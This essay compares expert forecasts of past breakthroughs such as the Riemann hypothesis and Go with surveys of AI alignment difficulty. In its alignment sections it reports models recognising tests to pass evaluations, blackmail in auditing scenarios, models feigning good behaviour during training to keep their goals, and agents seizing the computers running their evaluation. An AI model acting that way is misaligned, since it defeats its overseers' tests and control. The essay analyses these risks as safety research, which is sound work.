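Forecasters were probably reacting to public results. In August Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a new result on the zeta function. The hypothesis is that all the important points where this function equals zero lie on a single line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

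On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeta function's nontrivial zeros at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even this weaker result in his lifetime.

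Some very good mathematicians did not think this meant the full proof was near. About ten days later, Terence Tao of UCLA said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050", according to a list of failed predictions that thezvi quoted. In March he had explained that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. That was a sensible reason to expect a long wait, but it was little help in predicting how fast an AI system might find the connection.

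In a discussion under Computational Complexity's *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime* (2022), Gasarch recalled that the number theorist Larry Washington had expected a proof in Gasarch's lifetime but not in his own, though Washington was only about ten years older. Gasarch thought people had recently made some progress on the problem when Washington said this, but that it had since died down.

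A few people came much closer. On 21 December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt 200 dollars, at even odds, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and Schwartz won. On 20 July 2026 someone posting as Myk wrote a story in which it was proved on 21 November, the day the Lean community certified the actual proof. In the same story, P turns out to equal NP in January 2027 and Gödel's theorem collapses in February, so the correct date looks more like luck than foresight, since someone will name the right day if enough people guess.

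Traders in the play-money market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave an accepted proof a 14 per cent chance in one reading from the winter before the proof and 25 per cent in another. About twenty people had taken part, and their bets were tiny, so the difference means little.

Alpöge had known of a proof for at least a few days. The last entry in his timeline, described in International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), is a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. Other mathematicians had known for months that Alessandro Maria Masullo was writing a proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though by his own account it still has problems. A poll of number theorists that autumn could have reflected some of this knowledge, but only if those mathematicians had answered and felt free to use what they knew.

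When someone asked Claude for the chance that an effort of this kind would prove the hypothesis within 40 days, it answered 0.05 per cent. It later said its biggest error was not considering that the person might be asking because a proof already existed. Gasarch's question about the three theorists at the door tested the same kind of inference.

Hardly anyone was surprised by which way the answer went. In Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 forecasters gave a 92 per cent chance that the hypothesis was true if someone settled it by 2100, which scores 0.01. Experts and forecasters predicted the answer correctly but missed the date by years or decades.

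Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the Lean checks of the proof and found no errors. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, because its rules predated AI.

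Opinion about P versus NP then changed much faster than it had before the proof. In real-money markets, the chance of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent in a week. thezvi called this an overreaction, though he thought 5 per cent had been too low. For the Riemann hypothesis, the change in opinion came too late to be useful. For P versus NP, it might be an early signal or a repeat of the premature optimism of the 1980s. MathWorld reports that in 2026 a group of experts assessed a partial solution to the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven, but the central question of the mass gap is still open.

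### Go

The evidence on computer Go consists of remarks by individuals, with no surveys or stated probabilities. In 1997, soon after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go fan Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to do the same in Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. Soon afterwards, Coulom guessed that machines needed perhaps another ten years to win without one, though he added that he didn't like making predictions.

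DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed. Informed opinion had become much more hopeful before the breakthrough. But Hut and Coulom have different expertise, so the drop from Hut's hundred years to Coulom's ten is a poor measure of how far opinion among programmers had moved.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016. Even after learning of it, Lee Sedol expected to win his own match against AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, and he lost 4–1. He had judged AlphaGo by its games against Fan, but DeepMind had kept improving it since then, and only the company knew by how much.

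### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from another conjecture, about elliptic curves. This connected a problem that had been isolated for three centuries to a central question in modern number theory, which should have made a proof seem more likely.

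In 1989 Gasarch saw an episode of *Star Trek* in which Fermat's Last Theorem was still unproved in the distant future. He asked Washington when he expected a proof, and Washington said within ten years. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, repaired a gap in it with Richard Taylor in 1994, and published it in 1995, four years before Washington's ten years were up.

Ribet was less hopeful. He later recalled that he had been among the great majority who thought the conjecture about elliptic curves was completely inaccessible. If he remembered correctly, he did not expect a proof soon, even though he had made the publicly visible progress toward one. Wiles had information that others lacked, since he had begun working on the proof in secret in 1986, after he heard of Ribet's result.

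We have no dated estimate from before 1986 to compare with Washington's. Gasarch also wrote his account 33 years after the conversation, and people are more likely to remember a forecast that came true. In the same post, he says one of his poll respondents suggested that nobody should be more than 1/ln(x) confident in a prediction x years ahead. That would have limited Washington to about 43 per cent. A reader pointed out that the formula gives probabilities above 1 for predictions less than 2.7 years ahead.

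### Gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916. In 2004 the bookmaker Ladbrokes offered odds of 500 to 1 against anyone detecting them by 2010. It cut the odds sharply after people, including some physicists in the field, bet on a detection. Nobody had detected any waves by the deadline, so the bets lost.

A bookmaker shortens odds to limit its losses, so the change reflected how much people were betting and not necessarily a considered view of the chances. Physicists had better information in 2010, when the American LIGO and European Virgo teams published an estimate for their upgraded detectors. At full sensitivity, they expected to detect about 40 collisions between neutron stars a year, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 400.

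LIGO first detected gravitational waves, from two black holes, on 14 September 2015, just as its upgraded detectors were starting work. A survey of physicists in 2014 might well have found them confident of a detection, because LIGO's scientists could calculate roughly what the upgrade would achieve. That reason for confidence doesn't apply to a mathematical conjecture.

### Putting the cases together

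The table includes earlier forecasting cases with at least two dated views, or a view and a later revision, which give some idea of how confidence changed.

| | Breakthrough followed | No breakthrough in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rose | Olympiad gold; Riemann hypothesis; Go; drugs that change personality (1964 panel) | P versus NP in the 1980s; a machine that passes IQ tests (1964 panel); gravitational waves by 2010 |
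| Confidence did not rise | Navier–Stokes; Unique Games Conjecture; fusion ignition; Dolly | Preventing metastasis; P versus NP, 2002–2012; P = BPP; fusion power, 1992–2012 |

Fermat's Last Theorem is left out because it has only one dated estimate, and the exponential time hypothesis is left out because nobody seems to have recorded when they expected an answer. P = BPP is included based only on Gasarch's statements. In about 2012 he could imagine a proof in his lifetime, and in 2022 he wrote that he had become "less imaginative".

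In three of the four successes where confidence rose, a system had just done something close to the final achievement, or someone had just proved a weaker statement. Razborov also proved a weaker statement than P ≠ NP, his theorem on monotone circuits, but P versus NP is still open forty years later. Experts react to visible progress, but they can't reliably tell how much more is needed.

Taken at face value, the table suggests that a rise in expert confidence barely predicts a breakthrough. Confidence rose before four of the eight breakthroughs (50 per cent) and in three of the seven cases without one (43 per cent). At those rates, a rise should raise a 5 per cent chance of a solution to only about 6 per cent.

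That result is fragile. Gravitational waves could move to the other column because they were detected five years after the deadline. The shares would then be 56 and 33 per cent, and the 5 per cent figure would rise to 8. Both 1964 cases are also doubtful because the organisers reworded the questions between rounds. Ignition might have belonged in the top row if someone had polled physicists after the record shot of August 2021.

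The bottom right cell is the biggest problem. It should contain nearly every open problem in nearly every decade, because most problems stay open while nobody becomes more hopeful. Hardly anyone collects estimates in those cases, and the cell's four examples are there only because somebody happened to ask. If confidence rises in only 5 per cent of uneventful periods, a rise is ten times as likely before a breakthrough as in an uneventful period, and seeing one should raise the estimated chance of a breakthrough from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. Forgotten waves of optimism that led to no breakthrough would lower that figure, and we don't know how many there have been.

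The eight breakthroughs aren't independent. AI systems produced four of them within about sixteen months, so a forecaster who misjudged the speed of AI progress would have been wrong about all four for the same reason. To get a usable rate, someone would need to choose a long list of open problems in advance and ask the same experts about all of them every few years, including the ones where nothing happens.

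## How AI alignment differs from these problems

Alignment researchers already use P versus NP to describe how hard their own problem might be. In 2023 Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe, with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a post from July 2023, divided the range more finely. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, gave his position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). He puts the problem no higher than the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, but doubts that it is quite as hard as P versus NP.

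But alignment differs from P versus NP in more than difficulty. The table compares alignment with three of the older problems on five properties that affect what we can learn from a poll.

| | P versus NP | Fusion power | Disease cures | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement | Yes | Yes, once someone names the event | Depends on the disease and the meaning of "cure" | No |
| Accepted check | Proof | Energy and electricity measurements | Trials and long follow-up | Tests of current models, but none for systems that people can't follow |
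| Fixed target | Yes | Physics yes, competitive price no | Mostly, though viruses and tumours evolve | Changes as models grow more capable |
| Independent of what experts believe and do | Answer yes, date no | Physics yes, date no | Biology yes, date no | No |
| Chance to try again | Unlimited | Yes, at a cost | Yes, though patients may be harmed | Yes so far, disputed for more powerful systems |

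### What would count as solving it

Theorists who disagree about P versus NP disagree about the same statement, but researchers are still working out what it would mean to solve alignment. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* requires, as part of its definition of a solution, that people can get a significant share of the benefits of superintelligent AI from some of the superintelligent systems. Someone who only wants to avoid a catastrophe could consider the problem solved even if that condition isn't met.

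Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, treats alignment as two problems in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). He thinks work on aligning today's models is going well, and wrote in January 2026 that he had never been more optimistic. But he calls aligning systems far more capable than people "an unsolved problem". Hubinger holds much the same views. If a pollster asked either man how hard alignment is, his answer would depend on which problem he had in mind.

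Other researchers doubt that the problem will arise in the form their colleagues fear. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects superintelligence built with current methods to go "catastrophically wrong". It also cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. LeCun might rate alignment as easy because he rejects Scher's forecast, not because he knows of a better technique.

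This makes a poll less informative, because its average combines answers to different questions. The average could also fall because respondents had started thinking about today's chatbots instead of future systems. Pollsters can fix much of this by asking about a specific event, as they can for fusion by asking about fusion power on the grid instead of "fusion".

### Why a passed test is weaker than a checked proof

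Lean checks a proof about every whole number by confirming that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so the theorem holds even for numbers that nobody has tested. The core of the checker is a small program that can be far simpler than the person or AI system that wrote the proof, and the writer's motives make no difference. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement isn't the one people meant.

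Researchers have no accepted way to state "this model will behave well" as a theorem that Lean could check. Developers instead test models on a sample of situations. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 situations drawn at random from those it will meet in use, its developers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000, because the upper limit after n successes and no failures is roughly 3/n. With a million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures daily. The limit applies only to situations like those in the sample, and developers can't safely include a real opportunity for a powerful model to escape their control.

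Tests are even weaker evidence of alignment if a model can recognise them. Suppose a developer is 80 per cent sure that a model is aligned, and that an aligned model would pass a test 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass should raise the developer's confidence to 95 per cent. But if a misaligned model usually notices that it is being tested, and so passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass should raise the developer's confidence only to 81 per cent.

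One of the early developers of Lean, who now works at OpenAI, thinks this is already happening. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, the researcher predicts that developers will create measures of alignment and that these "will go up like every other benchmark", whether or not the models are aligned. On this view, today's models may already be as capable as models can get before reassuring test results stop being trustworthy.

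Leike has some evidence against this, at least for 2025 models. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 better at detecting when it was being tested. After the company removed the data, the model detected tests less often and also misbehaved less. If its good scores had come mainly from detecting tests, removing the data should have made it misbehave more.

Leike's main measure is automated auditing. One AI model puts the model being tested into an invented scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model judges the result. Claude models improved a great deal on this measure between May and November 2025. Leike calls the method very imperfect, and it is a company's assessment of its own product. He also wrote before the Hugging Face incident later in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running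 their evaluation.

AI systems could behave well in tests whether alignment was easy or very hard. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques were already largely sufficient; in the intermediate one, alignment was achievable with substantial scientific and engineering effort; in the pessimistic one, it was essentially unsolvable. The company warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed.

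In a very small play-money market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, traders bet on which of these scenarios Anthropic will endorse before 2030. They gave the intermediate scenario 56 per cent, the optimistic one 11 per cent, the pessimistic one 4 per cent, and no such statement 29 per cent. The organisers can settle these bets, but only by scoring traders on Anthropic's opinion instead of on how hard the problem turned out to be.

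The lack of an accepted way to check whether alignment has been solved would by itself only make polls harder to score. Polls on P versus NP have also gone unscored for decades, although theorists know what a proof would look like. The larger problem for alignment is that the experts' evidence may be biased in one direction. If models get better at passing tests without becoming better aligned, researchers could still grow more hopeful, which would make a shift towards optimism less informative.

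### Whether the problem gets harder as models improve

Unlike a proof that P and NP differ, which would have been just as valid in 1971 as today, an alignment method that works on one generation of models may not work on the next.

Leike describes current work as being "on easy mode" because human reviewers can still follow what models do, so they can find and correct mistakes. Reviewers lose this ability once a model's work becomes too complex for them to understand. Anthropic's 2023 account compared this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. P versus NP is about whether finding an answer is harder than checking one, whereas in alignment people may be unable to do even the checking.

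Hubinger also expects misaligned models to become harder to catch. Training favours the characters a model can play well. A weak model can imitate a villainous AI from fiction fairly well, but it is poor at imitating how a real superintelligence might act, so training discards the second character, which a more capable model might play well. He thinks the misbehaviour seen so far, such as blackmail, comes from imitating fictional villains because it is so theatrical.

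Hubinger's greatest worry is training models on long tasks, such as running a business for profit. This rewards a model for gaining money and influence, and could produce a model with long-term goals of its own. Such a model would have a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers would not change those goals. Training based only on results would then have nothing to correct. Developers had done little training on long tasks when Hubinger wrote.

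Early in 2024 he had given this scenario a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and the selection of misaligned characters 10 to 15 per cent. He gave 5 to 10 per cent to a third scenario, in which misalignment arises from pre-training, the stage when a model learns to predict text. By November 2025 he had lowered that last figure to between 1 and 5 per cent, because larger models had shown no sign of such misalignment. This was a sensible response to evidence, but he had already rated that scenario the least likely of the three to be catastrophic, and it made up less than a fifth of his original total, using the midpoint of each range.

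Soares, a researcher at MIRI, predicts a more abrupt change, which he calls the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly become general and many of the properties that kept it aligned break down.

A reader commented on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that each aligned model can help supervise a successor that is only slightly more capable, so the gap between them never has to be large. Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and might well work, but argued that the gap between successive models keeps widening because abilities are growing exponentially. Another reader, who had worked on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, pointed out that this depends on the units. If the length of task that models can complete goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, the gaps grow when measured in hours but stay the same when measured in doublings.

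Neither unit measures how much harder supervision becomes. Experiments in which weaker supervisors try to control a stronger model would be better evidence. The first reader cited a successful one, in which people without the relevant expertise supervised a stronger model with AI help. Hubinger answered that Anthropic still relied heavily on direct human review.

Alignment could also improve but still fall behind what people need. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have been more aligned on several measures, but the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

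An alignment solution is useful only if it arrives before the systems that need it, which complicates questions about when alignment will be solved. Suppose experts' median forecasts are 20 years for a solution and 10 years for superintelligence. If each has a constant chance of arriving per year, independent of the other, there is a 33 per cent chance that the solution comes first. Now suppose that in the next poll the medians are 15 years and 5. The experts have become more optimistic about alignment, but the chance that the solution comes first has fallen to 25 per cent. A poll that asked only about alignment would not show this fall.

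### What experts and developers do about it

What people think about P versus NP affects when someone proves the answer, but not what the answer is. Whether AI systems end up aligned depends on how carefully people build them.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the risk of an AI takeover in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a series of lectures from November. He said that there is no reference class to consult, so any figure is someone's subjective opinion. In his view, developing AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He expected the real risk to be lower because developers would not go as fast as possible, but he still thought it exceptionally high.

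A warning can therefore become less accurate because people act on it. Suppose the risk would be 50 per cent if nobody worried and 10 per cent if everyone was certain of disaster, and that it falls in a straight line between the two. If experts announce 50 per cent, people take precautions and the risk drops to 30 per cent. Only an announcement of about 36 per cent would still be correct after people had acted on it. Gordon and Helmer made the same argument about forecasts in general, and here too experts could find the correct figure only if they knew how people would react.

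In alignment, unlike in fusion, what people write can affect the behaviour of the system they are writing about. Hubinger describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on invented documents about a type of AI with certain bad habits. When they then trained it to show some of those habits, it showed the others as well.

A person's risk estimate is also a poor guide to how difficult they think the technical problem is. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares writes that he is pessimistic in large part because almost nobody works on the obstacles he considers central. He rejects the common belief that his pessimism comes from finding alignment extraordinarily difficult technically. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even if alignment were no harder than that, we would probably die unless governments and developers took the danger more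 seriously.

This dependence on human choices mostly makes polls about risk harder to score. If experts put the risk at 50 per cent and nothing goes wrong, they may have been mistaken, or people may have acted on the warning. Questions that specify how developers will behave would help, much as ERDA gave a separate fusion date for each budget.

One advantage of surveys on AI alignment difficulty is that the answers can reveal what respondents are likely to do, since many of them help decide how companies train and test their models. The P versus NP polls offered little information of that kind.

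### Whether a failure allows another try

When a proof fails, mathematicians lose some time and can try again. The National Ignition Facility missed its target of fusion ignition in 2012 and reached it ten years later. Researchers disagree about whether they will always get another chance after a failure in AI alignment.

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) contains the best-known argument that alignment researchers won't get unlimited retries. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had those retries and a hundred years. He is concerned about the "first critical try", when a system is powerful enough that a mistake can't be undone.

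Hubinger's critic in the comments compared alignment to bridge building, where engineers use what they learn from one collapse to design the next bridge. He thought no new model would be far enough ahead of the others to take over. Hubinger agreed that a single model was unlikely to gain such an advantage, but thought people could still lose the chance to try again. A misaligned model that helps design its successor could pass on its goals, and the developers might notice only after they had handed over a great deal of power.

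A reply to another copy of the steam-engine essay suggested that the first critical try might never come if progress is slow enough and tests on current models carry over to later ones. The blogger thezvi (2026) singled out a similar disagreement in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano thinks that humanity might not recover from an incident like the one at Hugging Face if it involved a much more capable model. thezvi suspected that many people don't believe this, and that their view of the whole risk depends on that disbelief.

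If there is only one try at AI alignment, experts' forecasts about it will be less reliable, because forecasters learn from seeing their predictions fail. Any record of how the forecasts turned out would also favour the optimists, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record that the pessimists had been right. The bias is similar to that in a list of solved conjectures, which leaves out those that are still open.

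### How far the comparison holds

*How hard a problem is alignment?* tests Olah's scale by estimating the work that went into each problem, mostly with the help of language models. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and that reaching the Moon took more than 3 million. Its estimates for work so far are 3,600 to 27,000 person-years on alignment and only 3,000 to 6,000 on P versus NP. The author concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, and guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 per cent of the work.

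The figures are too rough to support that conclusion by themselves, but they do show that effort is a poor measure of difficulty. Theorists have spent far less time on P versus NP than engineers spent on Apollo, and they still have no proof. Adding people to a problem helps when they know what to do next.

The same essay says that to put alignment alongside P versus NP, someone would have to believe that most current work is useless for controlling superintelligence and that the solution depends on an abstract advance hardly anyone is looking for. The essay argues that this view is probably wrong, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions. But the history of P versus NP is a reason not to dismiss it, since Razborov's theorem about monotone circuits was real progress on an easier problem and did not carry over to the harder one.

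Christiano's position in November 2026 was closer to the pessimists'. Patel (2026) reported in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That alone doesn't mean failure is likely. If three independent approaches each had a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 78 per cent. But if all three rely on tests that a capable model can recognise, they may fail together, and a second or third approach will add little.

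Fusion and medicine are better precedents than P versus NP for a loosely defined goal. Doctors had no single definition of a cure for HIV, but they could measure whether a drug kept the virus under control. Fusion researchers could measure ignition even though a power station was still far off. Alignment also has intermediate goals. Leike wants to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, then use it to work on superintelligence. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a similar plan, which OpenAI announced in July 2023, when Leike worked there, with a four-year deadline. Leike's 2026 essay keeps the plan but gives no date.

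Some of the smaller problems in alignment are well-posed. One is whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full ability of a stronger model. Researchers measure this by the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the strong model's best that the strong model closes under weak supervision. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong model gets 70 per cent under its supervision but could get 80 per cent with perfect training, the share is one half. Researchers can calculate this only when they already know the right answers. Leike reports little progress on hard tasks where even experts struggle to judge the result, despite work over much of 2025.

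Researchers also build "model organisms", AI models that they deliberately make misaligned to study them, as biologists study fruit flies. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that success and failure are measurable in these settings. A team can hide a flaw in a model and see whether another team's method finds it. Researchers can't yet measure how closely a flaw they planted resembles one that develops unnoticed in a far more capable system.

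Researchers who accept the same measurements still disagree about that last step. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil differed over how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. A poll could ask both whether next year's models will pass a particular audit, and score their answers within a year. As with ignition and fusion power, a pass might give neither a reason to change his forecast for the larger problem.

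## What the record implies for surveys of alignment difficulty

AI Impacts, the research group that published Bergal's study of how long conjectures stay open, asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, 57 per cent said it was harder. Researchers rated it harder in 2022 than in 2016, so the longest series of answers shows no sign that experts think the problem is getting easier. Most other surveys that people cite on the subject measure opinion about the risk of a catastrophe or about research funding, which can change while opinion about difficulty stays the same.

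### The question AI Impacts asks

Respondents first read a summary of a 2014 argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which holds that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They are then asked whether this is an important problem, how valuable it is to work on it today, and "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that in 2023, 36 per cent chose "harder" and 21 per cent chose "much harder". More than half considered the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, possibly because they thought of it as a problem for future systems.

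All the respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and few specialised in alignment. Of the people AI Impacts contacted, 17 per cent took part in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023. Almost all the 2023 questions were the same as in the two earlier surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. After they removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Portfolio gives these researchers' answers about extinction, timelines and safety research, but not about how hard alignment is.

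The series has better figures on the related question of how much society should prioritise research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. The table shows the share of respondents who wanted this research prioritised more. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
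| People who answered this question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 | – |
| Want more AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

### Checking the trend

The rise from 49 to 68 per cent is too large to be chance. Two random samples of 167 and 263 people from a group whose opinion had not changed would differ by more than about 9 points only one time in twenty. The two later rises of 2 points each are too small to mean much. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which describes a separate survey of researchers, gives the 2016 figure as 47 per cent instead of 49, so two published accounts of the same poll differ by as much as each later rise.

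In that separate survey, 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have more priority, but its definition of safety was broader and included making AI systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy". Some people would agree with that because they want more reliable software, even if they aren't worried about advanced AI.

Even a large rise between two surveys can come from a change in who responded. AI Impacts invites people who published in the previous year, and the field grew quickly after 2016. Suppose that four-fifths of the 2022 respondents had entered the field since 2016, and that 49 per cent of the rest still wanted more safety research, as before. If 73 per cent of the newcomers wanted it, the overall figure would be 68 per cent without anyone having changed their mind. To rule this out, AI Impacts would need to report returning and new respondents separately, as Gasarch partly did for P versus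 NP.

Grace and colleagues did check the effect of another change in the sample, which expanded from authors at two conferences in 2022 to authors at six publication venues in 2023. The 58 per cent of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences held opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider invitation list probably made little difference.

The format was also more stable than in the P versus NP polls, although the share of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73 per cent in 2022 to 95 per cent in 2023. If people who found the questions on risk far-fetched were more likely to quit, the 2022 results would exaggerate concern.

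### Recomputing the 57 per cent

Gasarch's web form had no "don't know" option, and those answers disappeared from his poll. The question about alignment's hardness doesn't have one either. Its five answers run from "much easier" to "much harder". Someone without an opinion has to skip the question or guess, and "as hard" is the obvious guess.

More than 90 per cent of the people who saw each question answered it. If 10 per cent skipped this one, the 57 per cent of respondents who said "harder" or "much harder" were 51 per cent of those who saw it. If instead 20 of every 100 answers came from people who had no opinion and ticked "as hard", the share among people with an opinion would be 57 out of 80, or 71 per cent. AI Impacts could therefore move the result by up to 20 points by adding a "don't know" box and changing how it counted the people who ticked it.

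The people who never opened the survey matter more, because they outnumber the respondents by more than five to one. If researchers who think alignment is hard were one and a half times as likely to take part as other researchers, the true share would be about 47 per cent, no longer a majority. Some evidence counts against a bias this large. The organisers paid people to take part and gave few hints about the content beforehand, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a bias that would change the results much. But the response rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Portfolio adds that the fourth survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The survey may therefore be missing many of the people who work on aligning the most capable models.

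The question's wording is also a problem, because respondents rate how hard alignment is *compared with other problems in AI*, many of which have become much easier since 2016. A researcher who rated alignment and machine translation equally hard in 2016 could reasonably call alignment harder today, even if it is as hard as before. A shift towards "harder" may therefore reflect progress on other problems, and progress on alignment could leave the answers unchanged if the rest of the field advanced at the same rate.

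It is also difficult to think of an event that would show a "much harder" answer from 2023 to be wrong. Researchers have no accepted way to check a solution to alignment, and even if they did, they would still need to measure the difficulty of the problems alignment was compared with.

### How a median can double

The fourth survey's most widely reported result is about the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general version of this question rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, but this may not mean that researchers now think the risk is twice as high.

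The rest of the data shows a much smaller change. AI Impacts put three versions of the question to different groups. In 2023, about 47 per cent of the 2,637 people across the three groups gave at least a 10 per cent chance (47 per cent of 1,321, 51 per cent of 661 and 41 per cent of 655). In 2024, 51 per cent of 1,489 people across the three versions did.

The share therefore rose by 4 or 5 points. The median doubled because people tend to answer in round numbers, so it stays at 5 per cent until half of the respondents say 10 or more, and then jumps to 10. On the general version, 47 per cent had already answered 10 or more in 2023, so another 3 people in every 100 were enough to move the median.

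A rise of this size would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the two groups of respondents probably did differ a little. But small changes in wording have a similar effect. In 2023, 51 per cent of those asked about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI gave them at least a 10 per cent chance. A smaller share gave that chance when asked the general version of the question, even though it includes these catastrophes and so can't consistently be given a lower probability.

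A year earlier, concern had seemed to be falling. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from advanced AI dropped from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023. The next year's results gave reason to doubt that this drop reflected progress on alignment. The opinions in the fourth survey were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predated the Hugging Face incident.

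### People closer to the problem

Specialists in alignment have answered several smaller surveys, most of them about risk rather than difficulty. An early one was Rob Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021). A reader who compared it with about 15 earlier estimates was surprised that its results were roughly the fourth highest. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, spring 2024) reported on about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares them with about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, from which many people in AI safety come, on subjects from personality traits to views about the field. Neither survey can show a trend by itself.

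The newest survey of this kind, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, covers 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk who answered in February and agreed to share their responses. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent and their mean was 34 per cent, compared with 10 and 18 per cent in the latest AI Impacts survey. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

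The leaders may be more worried because they know more about the problem. But people who are worried are also more likely to choose this work and to get invited to such a summit. One reader estimated that the group represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. The AI Impacts data has the same ambiguity, since respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. To separate knowledge from selection, someone could follow researchers who move into alignment from other fields and see whether their estimates then rise.

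The February survey had no direct question about difficulty, but some of its results might suggest that the leaders now find alignment easier. On a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more", their average rating was −0.14 for spending to address takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for spending to address people using AI to seize power. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent included technical safety research.

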